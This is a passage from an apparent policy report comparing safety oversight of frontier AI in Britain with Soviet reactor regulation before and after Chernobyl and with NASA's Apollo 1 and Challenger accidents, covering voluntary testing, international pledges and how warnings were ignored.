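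Spending is harder to compare because later announcements combine the institute's money with that of other programmes. The £500 million in the 2026 Budget also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The AI Security Institute's website currently lists more than £15 million in research grants, but these are only part of the institute's spending.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with bringing leading technical experts into government despite lower pay than in industry. They also report that its pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Both points suggest that the renaming did not weaken the institute. Its core testing stayed mostly the same, though the change was real for people who had wanted it to examine discrimination.

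### What the institute can and cannot do

The institute depends on the developer at the beginning and end of a test.

1. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer gives the institute access to a model before release.
2. Researchers measure dangerous capabilities and try to get around the model's safeguards.
3. They tell the developer about any weaknesses and inform ministers and allied governments.
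4. The developer decides what to fix and when to release the model.

The institute has no power to stop a model's release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the institute disagree about whether a model is safe. The MPs on the committee list ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any power to halt deployment and of defined risk thresholds. Without a threshold, an institute that could stop a release would still have no agreed point at which to do so.

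A foreign government can also put access at risk. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the institute had been one of only a few organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The institute confirmed that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

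Access had resumed by October. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged that a country relying on another's technology could not assume such arrangements would be permanent.

Parliament has also had difficulty getting access to the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to his committee's request to meet, and had then proposed a date when the committee's members were away.

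### The missing bill

The consultation on AI legislation was due in spring 2025, but by June the government had delayed the bill or dropped it from that session of Parliament. When an MP asked in July whether the institute would receive statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. That approach suits a medical tool or a lending system, but it gives nobody clear responsibility for a model that causes harm inside a developer's laboratory.

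In a January 2026 written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) declined to speculate about future legislation. In July, when peers asked about AI law, a minister told them about a "regulation for growth" bill.

The government published its fullest response to that summer's incidents on 7 September. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) warned that AI could pose a significant risk to public safety if its capabilities advanced faster than the means to control it. He announced £115 million for two programmes, one on biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents, and pointed to a cybersecurity bill for essential services. He did not propose a bill on frontier AI or new powers for the institute.

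Narayan went further in a speech in October, promising to "legislate wherever necessary". He also told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objects that the speech contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She is right about the legal position, because a company could ignore the minister's advice without breaking any rule he had announced.

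A British law could not easily control how most leading developers train their models, because they are in the United States and China. Parliament could, however, allow a company to sell a model in Britain only after the institute had tested it. Starmer described Britain as the world's third-largest AI market, so companies would have some reason to comply. But a company might respond by launching later in Britain, which would slow the rapid adoption the government has promised.

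### Are growth and safety compatible?

Ministers argue that safety makes growth possible. The announcement of the new name, reproduced in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, predicted that the institute would increase public confidence and so encourage people to use AI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) adds that the country will gain economically only if its infrastructure and businesses can withstand cyber and biological threats. The MPs who listed the ten gaps accept much of this, agreeing that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it. They also think the recent incidents have damaged that trust.

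The argument is strongest for dangers that customers notice. A hospital that finds errors in a diagnostic tool will stop buying it, so the supplier has a commercial reason to test. The argument is weaker for rare disasters, because people may trust a model that has never caused one, whatever the risk. As in China, the two goals can also conflict when a deadline is close.

*Shifting the UK's AI Focus*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, warns that Britain was neglecting an established strength. Sunak's government had built a reputation for leadership on AI safety. Labour kept the institute, but its plan gave safety and security much less prominence and focused on areas where Britain was weaker.

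In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, written for the think tank IPPR, Powell and Jung (2026) agree that Britain needs a stronger AI sector. But they object that European governments, including Britain's, judge success by investment and the sector's growth, and give much less thought to what AI should do for the public. They consider the benefits on offer, such as help with planning decisions, too small to justify the risks. By their standard, even a perfectly safe AI programme could fail if its gains went to a few companies.

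Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights held an inquiry into harms that the institute now leaves to others. In evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness expected the promised bill to cover only future models and do little about systems already in use. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 British regulators deal with AI, that none is dedicated to it, and that they wanted more money and closer cooperation. In September 2026 the committee called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

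The critics want different things, and a law on frontier models would satisfy only some of them. Such a law could guarantee the institute access to those models and still leave a person with no remedy against a biased hiring system.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Later summits had broader aims, and safety became a smaller part of the agenda.

| Summit | What governments agreed | What companies agreed |
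|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | To study the risks of frontier AI together | To give some governments a role in testing before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | To connect their safety institutes and work towards shared risk thresholds | To publish safety frameworks and withhold a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | To make AI inclusive, open and sustainable | No comparable safety pledge, though the Seoul frameworks were due |
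| New Delhi, February 2026 | To spread the benefits of AI and cooperate voluntarily on making it secure and trustworthy | To share data on how people use AI and test models in more languages |

The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, although China and dozens of other countries did. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. Britain objected that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Kyle announced the institute's new name three days after the summit ended, which is consistent with Britain's stated concern about security, but refusing to sign also avoided a disagreement with Washington. Both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contained no binding commitments.

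The Seoul pledge was the most specific, because companies promised to hold back a dangerous model. Many of them published frameworks, but Powell and Jung report that frontier companies have since removed firm commitments not to deploy models beyond certain capability levels until safety measures are proven. The governments have done no better on their promise about shared thresholds. In November 2026, MPs in Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, were still asking for a definition of acceptable risk.

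The scientific work has lasted longer. The Bletchley summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies similar to the British institute in ten other countries. Summits have therefore helped governments learn about the risks and given officials contacts in other countries.

The summits have put little visible pressure on national programmes. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul, then faced no diplomatic consequences when it began to prioritise speed. The voluntary commitments made by Chinese industry in December 2024 resemble some of those from Seoul, so the summits may have had some influence in China. It is hard to find a government that delayed a project, or gave anyone the authority to stop one, to keep a summit promise. None of the declarations made any benefit conditional on compliance.

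Governments can also be slow to ratify a binding agreement after signing it. Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in 2024, and in June 2026 a member of the Lords was still asking when the government would ratify it.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, wants to try again through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. On 30 November he called for a "Manchester Compact" under which people would keep control of AI, developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts would check how developers manage risk. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also announces a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham.

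Burnham, the head of government, acted on a warning letter from the institute. He had asked the institute to publish it, and the public could read it the same day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. But neither Burnham nor the institute had the legal power to stop a company from releasing a model, and his announcement did not include a bill to create that power.

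## The Soviet reactor programme before and after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. By August the Soviet authorities had reported 31 deaths and 135,000 evacuations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. The same state had planned, built, owned and inspected the reactor. Engineers in the state's design institutes had known for more than two years that the emergency shutdown system could briefly raise the reactor's power.

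### How a shutdown could raise the power

Chernobyl used the RBMK, a Soviet reactor type cooled by boiling water. In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release heat and more neutrons. In an RBMK, blocks of graphite slow the neutrons so that they split more atoms, while water carries away the heat and absorbs some of the neutrons. Steam absorbs far fewer, so when more water boils, the reaction speeds up, produces more heat and boils still more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* explains that a new RBMK core does not have one, but that Chernobyl's unit 4 had developed one by the time of the accident.

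Operators controlled the reaction with 211 rods, most of which they lowered into the core from above. The upper part of each rod absorbed neutrons. A length of graphite hung below it to keep water out of the channel when operators withdrew the absorber, but the rods' dimensions made this design faulty.

1. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite section sat in the middle of the core, which was 7 metres high. That left 1.25 metres of water in the channel above the graphite and another 1.25 metres below it.
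2. As the rod started to fall, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up.
3. The absorber was meanwhile entering the top of the core and slowing the reaction there.
4. If enough of the reaction was taking place near the bottom, the increase there could outweigh the reduction at the top until the absorber had moved further down.

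The control rods took 18 seconds to insert fully. The danger depended on the operating reactivity margin, roughly the amount of absorber still in the core, measured in rods. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992) includes a Soviet inquiry that cites calculations made after the accident. With a margin of about 30 rods, the shutdown system slowed the reaction strongly. With 15, the permitted minimum, it slowed the reaction only weakly for the first six seconds. With seven, it accelerated the reaction for the first eight seconds. The margin was about eight rods just before the explosion.

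According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, the operators seem to have believed that a margin of 15 was safe however they arranged the rods. They did not know that the rods could add power.

### Why the planners chose this reactor

In 1966 the Soviet government approved a plan to build 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1977, including 8 gigawatts from RBMKs. The design study for Chernobyl compared three reactor types and rated the RBMK worst on engineering and economic grounds. The ministries first chose a gas-cooled reactor but switched to the RBMK in 1969 because its equipment was easier to obtain.

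Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who chaired the Soviet inquiry, explained the choice of reactor in an interview with Nuclear Engineering International. He said the government wanted nuclear power so that it could export more oil and gas, but Soviet factories could not mass-produce the steel vessels that the main alternative design needed. The pressure on the programme therefore came mostly from output targets and the need for money, and there is little sign of a race against a foreign rival.

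Economic aims also affected the reactor's design. Designers extended the time each load of fuel burned, which made the void coefficient more strongly positive. They also made most emergencies trigger a controlled power reduction instead of a full shutdown, because the electricity grid relied heavily on these plants. Steinberg's commission concluded that the designers had judged the emergency system by how well it kept the power supply running, although its purpose was nuclear safety.

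A strong regulator could have challenged these decisions. Soviet rules required designers to list every departure from the safety standards and have each one authorised. The design of Chernobyl's third and fourth units broke several important rules, but the safety report contained no such list, and the supervisory bodies approved it in 1975.

Until 1984 the nuclear safety committee was a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose institutes had designed the RBMK, so the committee could not have refused a design without opposing its own ministry. The ministry also ran the Soviet nuclear weapons programme and had its own closed cities. Steinberg thought that freedom from outside criticism had made the ministry arrogant.

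### The warning at Leningrad

The first RBMK started up near Leningrad in 1973 and served partly as a test bed for the rest of the series. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, describe how an accident began there on the night of 30 November 1975, when an operator who meant to disconnect an idle turbine generator disconnected the working one instead. The reactor shut down automatically, and the staff restarted it with absorber equivalent to far fewer than 15 control rods in the core. The accident damaged fuel and released radioactivity. Yusov and colleagues conclude that Soviet nuclear plants put the plan for electricity output before the safety rules.

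The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. But in 1976 the ministry set up a commission on the safety of the design, and it called for urgent work on the effect of steam and on whether the shutdown system was adequate. The Kurchatov Institute, the RBMK's scientific supervisor, wanted an additional, faster system. These recommendations make little sense if the only problem was one badly made part. Nobody carried them out before the Chernobyl accident.

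Managers at the other RBMK plants did not learn the real cause. The official explanation blamed a faulty part, which concerned only one reactor, so the ministry had no reason to tell them. A design fault would have raised doubts about every RBMK in operation or under construction. Although an engineer from Chernobyl, Vitaly Borets, was training at Leningrad at the time, INSAG found in its 1992 report for the IAEA that Chernobyl's operating staff were unaware of the nature and causes of the accident.

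### Who knew about the rods

Engineers measured the rod effect in late 1983, during start-up tests at Ignalina in Soviet Lithuania and at Chernobyl's unit 4. The Chornobyl NPP museum page *Reasons and scale of the accident* confirms that they documented it that December. The Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter of 23 December that the effect was extremely dangerous. It proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting how many could be fully withdrawn.

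On 2 February 1984 NIKIET, the institute that had designed the reactor, wrote to other organisations about the effect. Forgotten Chernobyl, a history website, has published a translation of the letter with its mailing list, which includes the directors of the Kursk, Chernobyl, Smolensk and Ignalina plants, so Chernobyl's management was at least formally notified.

But the letter was reassuring. It described the effect as known, noted that it had never appeared when all the rods fell together, and explained that decisions on it had already been made. It suggested fully withdrawing no more than 150 rods and keeping the others at least half a metre inside the core. The letter did not warn that the shutdown button might make an emergency worse, and a director could easily have read it as a technical matter for the designers.

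The limit never appeared in the operating procedures. INSAG found a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur, and "apparently the matter was forgotten". The limit would not have been enough anyway. Steinberg's commission calculated that operators could have obeyed it with a margin of only three to five rods, well below the existing minimum of 15.

Secrecy made such failures more likely. NIKIET's letter identified the institutes by post-box numbers, a common Soviet way to hide military and nuclear organisations. Other warnings went only to the security services. In the secret memo *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*, Samoilov (1983), a KGB officer in Moscow, called Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl the country's most dangerous nuclear plants. He was worried that they lacked a protective shell and that the older units had no system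 to flood the core in an emergency. He did not mention the rods. Several parts of the state thus knew about some of the dangers, but the people in the control room knew about almost none of them.

### The unfinished safety test

Chernobyl's unit 4 went into service in December 1983, reportedly about three months ahead of schedule, without a test of its backup power that should have come first. If the plant lost its outside power supply, the designers planned to run the reactor's cooling pumps on electricity from the turbine generator as it slowed down.

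An attempt at unit 3 in 1982 had failed because the generator could not supply the required current for long enough. Engineers tried improved equipment in 1984 and 1985 and planned another test for April 1986. While this work continued, managers ran a new reactor for more than two years with a safeguard that nobody had shown to work.

The test was due on 25 April, when the reactor was to shut down for maintenance. At 14:00 the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked for a delay, and the reactor ran at half power until 23:10 with its emergency cooling system disconnected. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core and made the reactor harder to control.

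Shortly after midnight the thermal power fell to 30 megawatts, far below the 700 planned for the test. The staff raised it to only 200, with most of the control rods withdrawn, and decided to go ahead. The test began at 01:23:04. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the shutdown button, and within three seconds alarms showed power rising too fast. The surge burst fuel channels, and steam pressure threw off the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover.

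### Two inquiries and two explanations

The Soviet government offered the IAEA information about the accident on 9 May 1986, and Soviet experts presented their account in Vienna that August. They blamed an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff. They conceded that the reactor had a positive void coefficient, which Western officials immediately recognised as important, but did not disclose the design flaw in the control rods.

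In September, INSAG published its first report, INSAG-1, based on this account. Its members found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not look for alternatives, though they warned that such a quick report was unlikely to be right in every detail. In 1992, INSAG withdrew or changed several of its accusations.

| Accusation in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The staff ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which was forbidden | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
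| They disconnected the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer could authorise this, and it did not affect the accident, but leaving it off for so long showed a poor safety culture |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | The rules required them to block it at low power, and triggering it might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They let the reactivity margin fall too low | They did, but they had no convenient reading of it and did not know why it mattered so much |

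INSAG still considered the operators' actions badly judged, above all the decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was in an unplanned state. But it now gave more weight to the reactor's design and to the poor regulation that had allowed that design. The IAEA summarises the change as a shift of emphasis from the operating staff to the faulty control rods and safety systems.

The cause of the surge also remains uncertain. INSAG thought that the slowing pumps had probably added some power before the rods made things worse. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, objected in Nuclear Engineering International that the automatic controls had coped with the slight fall in water flow and that power had not risen. He had an obvious interest, since a Soviet court had sentenced him to ten years in a labour camp. Steinberg agrees that the surge began only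 after someone pressed the shutdown button. INSAG thought the exact order mattered less than the fact that designers had known of such a fault and left it in place.

The Soviet government had the better explanation within weeks. On 1 May 1986 Vladimir Volkov, a safety specialist at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, blaming the rods and the void coefficient. He sent the same explanation to the country's leaders on 9 May. Yet in June an official council chaired by Aleksandrov, whose own institute had supervised the science behind the reactor, attributed the accident solely to staff errors. According to Steinberg, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, also recognised the design errors that month. He does not know why the delegation in Vienna gave a different explanation, but suspects that the ministry persuaded the government to protect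 the industry's reputation.

Foreign analysts could not reproduce the published power surge from the Soviet data, so they looked for another possible source of power and identified the control rods. Soviet experts admitted the effect in 1987. The full account came from Steinberg's commission, which the Soviet regulator set up in 1990. NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give Steinberg the plant's recordings. He obtained them from the country's Supreme Court, which had kept the radioactive originals as evidence from the criminal case.

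An outside body that investigates through the responsible state therefore depends on what that state chooses to show it. INSAG had technical expertise but no independent access to the plant or its records. It could still have compared the Soviet explanation, which blamed the staff, with the Soviet repairs. Less than six weeks after the accident, officials had announced changes to the rods and the reactivity margin, which would have been strange priorities if the staff were the whole problem. Steinberg's commission later used this mismatch between explanation and repairs as evidence.

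INSAG-7 includes a second Soviet report, signed by the heads of the institutes that designed and supervised the reactor. Steinberg, who had worked at Chernobyl and might be expected to sympathise with its operators, says that the report's conclusions do not differ in principle from his own.

### What changed at home

The Soviet Union kept its remaining RBMKs and modified them. The IAEA lists these changes:

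- Engineers added up to 90 fixed absorbers to each core and used more highly enriched fuel, which made the void coefficient less dangerous.
- New rods no longer left a column of water at the bottom of the core. They went in within 12 seconds instead of 18.
- A separate fast system with 24 more rods could counteract a sudden loss of cooling water in under 2.5 seconds.
- Operators had to keep a margin of 43 to 48 rods, and a display in the control room showed the current figure. They could no longer run the reactor steadily below 700 megawatts or bypass its emergency protection while it was producing power.

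INSAG had not checked these measures itself and wrote only that it had "been told" of them. The measures dealt directly with the faults that had contributed to the accident, but they could not give the RBMK a full containment building. Steinberg complains that nobody has experimentally tested the claim that a modern RBMK could survive nine fuel channels rupturing at once.

The regulator improved more slowly. It brought in people with experience of running reactors, including Steinberg, and by 1990 it was strong enough to investigate the country's most powerful nuclear institutes. But in 1991 his commission found that the regulator still lacked a legal basis, enough staff and enough money. The Soviet Union had no nuclear law, and no organisation was fully responsible for a plant's safety. Russia and Ukraine both passed nuclear laws in 1995, after the Soviet Union broke up.

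Openness also came in stages. The government said nothing publicly until 28 April 1986, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. It then gave the IAEA a long but misleading account. In 1987 a court convicted five men from the plant and a regulatory inspector, but nobody from the design institutes. An official Soviet body could contradict the government's account only at the end of the decade, under Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness. Even then, Steinberg's superior warned him that an inquiry could have serious political consequences.

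### Peer review and a convention

Foreign governments had reason to press for more, since another accident could contaminate their own territory. Two of the responses relied on persuasion.

Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989. Its main tool is peer review. A team of experienced staff from other plants visits a site, watches people at work, compares what it sees with good practice and gives the operator a confidential report. Confidentiality encourages staff to admit problems to people who understand them, but it also prevents neighbouring countries from using the findings to demand repairs. WANO has no power to shut down a reactor. The reviews do address one cause of the Chernobyl accident, because they let plants learn from each other's experience without going through a ministry.

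The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994 and came into force in 1996. Its members must keep their regulators effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. They also submit national reports, which the other members question at meetings every three years. If a country cannot make an old reactor safe enough, it must plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible, but it may consider its energy needs and the economic effects. Each government decides whether its own reactors meet this test, and the convention sets no penalty for judging them too leniently. Russia joined in 1996 and kept all its RBMKs running.

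### Paying Ukraine to close Chernobyl

Chernobyl's three surviving reactors went back into service after the accident. A turbine fire closed unit 2 in October 1991, and Ukraine's parliament decided to shut the other two by the end of 1993. It reversed the decision in October 1993 because the newly independent country was short of energy.

By December 1995, the G7 had set up a fund, managed by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), for urgent repairs to Soviet-designed reactors. That month, the G7 and the European Commission signed a memorandum with Ukraine, promising grants and loans if the country closed Chernobyl by 2000. Unit 1 shut down on 30 November 1996 and unit 3 on 15 December 2000.

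The two sides argued throughout about what the money was for. Ukraine wanted help to finish two newer reactors that would replace the lost electricity. The EBRD approved a $215 million loan for them eight days before unit 3 closed, but Ukraine rejected the terms a year later and completed the reactors in 2004 without the loan. The memorandum achieved its main aim, but it took five years and left Ukraine feeling it had received less than it was promised.

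### Closure as a condition of EU membership

The European Union could offer membership, which was more valuable. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria all wanted to join, and each had Soviet-designed reactors that the EU did not believe could reach an acceptable standard at a reasonable cost. Lithuania had two large RBMKs at Ignalina. The six reactors at Bohunice in Slovakia and Kozloduy in Bulgaria were an early pressurised-water type, the VVER-440, which did not have the RBMK's control-rod fault but had no full containment building.

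In 1999 the three governments accepted closure dates, and that December the EU agreed to open membership negotiations with them. The accession treaties then made the remaining closures legally binding and provided money towards the costs.

| Plant | Closure dates | Initial compensation in the accession treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Ignalina, Lithuania | Unit 1: 31 December 2004; unit 2: 31 December 2009 | €285 million for 2004–2006 |
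| Bohunice V1, Slovakia | Unit 1: 31 December 2006; unit 2: 31 December 2008 | €90 million for 2004–2006 |
| Kozloduy 1–4, Bulgaria | Units 1 and 2: 31 December 2002; units 3 and 4: 31 December 2006 | €210 million for 2007–2009 |

These were the first payments. Between 1999 and 2020 the EU committed about €3.8 billion to the three programmes, to dismantle the reactors and fund replacement energy.

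The commitments held even when they became unpopular. Lithuania got most of its electricity from Ignalina, and a large majority of those who voted in a 2008 referendum wanted to keep it open. Turnout was too low for the result to count, and the plant closed on time. In January 2009, when Russian gas stopped flowing through Ukraine, Slovakia's government announced that it would restart the Bohunice reactor it had just shut down. The European Commission objected that this would break the treaty, and Slovakia gave up the plan when the gas returned.

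Conditionality was less effective at distinguishing between individual reactors. Bulgaria had spent heavily on Kozloduy's units 3 and 4, and an IAEA mission in 2002 found them comparable in safety to other plants of similar age. Both still had to close because the political agreement set closure dates instead of a safety standard that an improved reactor could meet.

### Did pressure need an offer behind it?

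Russia, by contrast, inherited 11 RBMKs and was not a candidate for EU membership. Western governments paid for safety equipment at some of its plants, but they could offer nothing worth the loss of so much electricity. Russia became a full member of the G8, the enlarged G7, in 1998 without closing any RBMKs. It extended the reactors' working lives from 30 years to about 45 and closed the first, at Leningrad, in December 2018, as new reactors became available to replace it. Seven were still running in early 2025.

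This fits the claim that pressure works only if the outside party has something to give, at least for reactor closures. But Russia also differed in having its own reactor designers, its own fuel industry and a much larger economy, so it might have resisted even a generous offer.

An offer did not always persuade a government to close its reactors. In 1993 Bulgaria accepted a grant for repairs at Kozloduy and agreed to close the oldest units within a few years if it had replacement power, but it kept them running until its EU membership was at stake. The EU later offered Armenia about €100 million to close its Soviet-built reactor. Armenia, which relied on the reactor for a large share of its electricity and could not replace it for anything near that sum, refused. Governments closed reactors when the offer was worth more to them than the reactor and required closure by a fixed date.

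The claim is wrong for other improvements. The Soviet Union began to modify its RBMKs within weeks of the accident, before any Western aid, because it could not risk another Chernobyl and wanted to keep the reactors running. Foreign scientists helped reveal the truth about the control rods, though all they could offer was calculations that the Soviet account could not explain.

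## The American space programme: Apollo 1, Challenger and Columbia

NASA, the American civilian space agency, has lost three crews in its spacecraft: one in a launch-pad fire in 1967, and two when the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia broke apart in 1986 and 2003. NASA ordered the spacecraft, ran the flights and decided whether each one was safe to launch, and no outside regulator could overrule it. Unlike the Soviet reactor ministry, it worked largely in public, and investigators published a detailed report within months of each accident. Readers can use the three reports to trace how long an accident changed NASA's priorities.

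### Apollo 1 and the race to the Moon

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person into space. Six weeks later President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to a Moon landing before the end of the decade. He set the deadline mainly because of competition with the Soviet Union. Congress funded the programme heavily to meet it, and in 1966 NASA received more than 4% of all federal spending.

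On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in a sealed spacecraft filled with pure oxygen. NASA had used pure oxygen on all its earlier crewed flights because it needed simpler and lighter equipment than a mixture of gases. In space the cabin pressure would be about a third of normal air pressure, but for the rehearsal it was slightly above normal, so ordinary materials could burn fiercely. A fire broke out, probably because of an electrical fault, and killed all three men. The hatch opened inwards against the cabin pressure and took at least 90 seconds to remove. The planners had not classified the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel.

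NASA did not fly a crew for almost 21 months after the Apollo 1 fire. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards within seconds, replaced many flammable materials and added nitrogen to the cabin's oxygen before launch. Other work continued, including uncrewed tests of the Moon rocket, so the programme was delayed by less than 21 months. The Soviet programme also lost time after a cosmonaut died in April 1967 when his parachute failed. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, five months before the deadline.

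NASA still took some major risks after the fire. In December 1968 it sent three astronauts around the Moon on the Saturn V rocket, which had flown only twice, never with a crew, and had suffered engine failures and severe vibration on its second flight. NASA chose this plan partly because the lunar lander was late and partly because American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union might send a crew around the Moon first.

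### A target of 24 flights a year

NASA had promised that its next spacecraft, the Space Shuttle, would make access to space cheap and routine, but the cost per flight would fall only if the Shuttle flew often. In July 1982, after four test flights, President Ronald Reagan made it the country's main launcher for civil and military missions.

After the Challenger accident, Reagan appointed a commission chaired by William Rogers, a former secretary of state. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes how NASA first considered a flight every week and in 1985 was still projecting 24 a year by 1990. NASA flew nine in 1985, and the commission doubted that it could have flown the 15 scheduled for 1986.

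NASA had not paid for the people and parts that such a schedule required. In October 1985 it cut $83.3 million from the $285.3 million its managers needed for spare parts and related support. To prepare Challenger, technicians took 45 parts from other shuttles. Some contract staff worked at least 72 hours a week. Flights were so close together that officials reviewed Challenger's readiness while the previous mission was still in orbit, before anyone could inspect the earlier mission's boosters for damage.

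The commission questioned the people involved in the launch decision and found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed them to launch. The pressure came from the flight rate. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which held its own inquiry, also blamed the drive for 24 flights a year.

### How O-ring damage became acceptable

Two solid-fuel boosters provided most of the thrust at lift-off. Morton Thiokol built each booster in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. Putty protected the rings from the burning fuel, and the second ring backed up the first. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch either ring.

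Engineers found problems long before the Challenger accident. According to the Rogers Commission, managers at Thiokol and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, accepted more and more damage to them.

| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure, the joint opened slightly instead of closing | Kept the basic design, although engineers at Marshall called it unacceptable |
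| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a ring by 1.3 mm | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
| February 1984 | Two more rings had eroded | Accepted erosion of up to 2.3 mm, because a ring with 2.4 mm missing had sealed in a test |
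| January 1985 | Soot had passed the first ring on the coldest launch so far, at 12°C (53°F) | Called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A ring at the nozzle had never sealed and lost 4.3 mm, and its backup was damaged | Imposed a formal restriction on launches, then waived it for every flight |

The 2.3 mm limit depended on the ring sealing. The April 1985 damage showed that the ring could fail to seal, but the new restriction covered only the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked why the failure of one analysis had not cast doubt on the similar analysis for the joints between segments.

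An attempt to make the joints safer had probably increased the damage. Before each flight, technicians tested the seals with compressed air, and NASA raised the pressure so that the putty could not hide a leak. But the higher pressure made holes in the putty, through which hot gas later reached the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in a joint between segments, compared with more than half of the flights after the change.

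Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, approved the waivers. The senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the restriction or the waivers. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to mark the problem as closed while engineers were still working on it. When the commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it."

### The night before the launch

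On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted that the temperature would fall well below freezing overnight. Thiokol had tested how quickly the rings' rubber sprang back after being squeezed. At 38°C it stayed in contact with the metal, but at 10°C it had not regained contact after ten minutes. A cold ring might therefore not spring back fast enough to keep the joint sealed as it opened.

1. At about 20:45 Thiokol's engineers in Utah began presenting their concerns to NASA by telephone. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching below 12°C, the lowest ring temperature on any previous flight.
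2. Mulloy disputed the evidence and objected to what he saw as a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. He later said that such a rule might have delayed the flight until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it.
3. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching with a sketch and photographs of the soot. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.
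4. Four managers made the final decision without the engineers. At about 23:00 Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and recommended launching. Nobody on the call objected.
5. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, continued to argue for a delay. NASA's managers told him that the decision was not his concern. Soon afterwards they telephoned the Shuttle programme manager about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings.

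Challenger launched the next morning with its booster joints at about −1°C. A joint in the right-hand booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

Hardy's answer gave Thiokol the power, in practice, to stop the launch, but the company depended on NASA for business. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. They had also accepted a reversal of the usual burden of proof. A contractor normally had to show that its booster was ready to fly, but Lund testified that his team had tried that night to prove the booster would fail and had been unable to do so.

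The evidence was stronger than it appeared during the call. Managers compared only flights with damaged rings and saw no clear pattern, since damage had occurred at both 12°C and 24°C. When all flights are counted, damage in the joints between segments occurred on three of the 20 at 19°C or above and on all four at 17°C or below.

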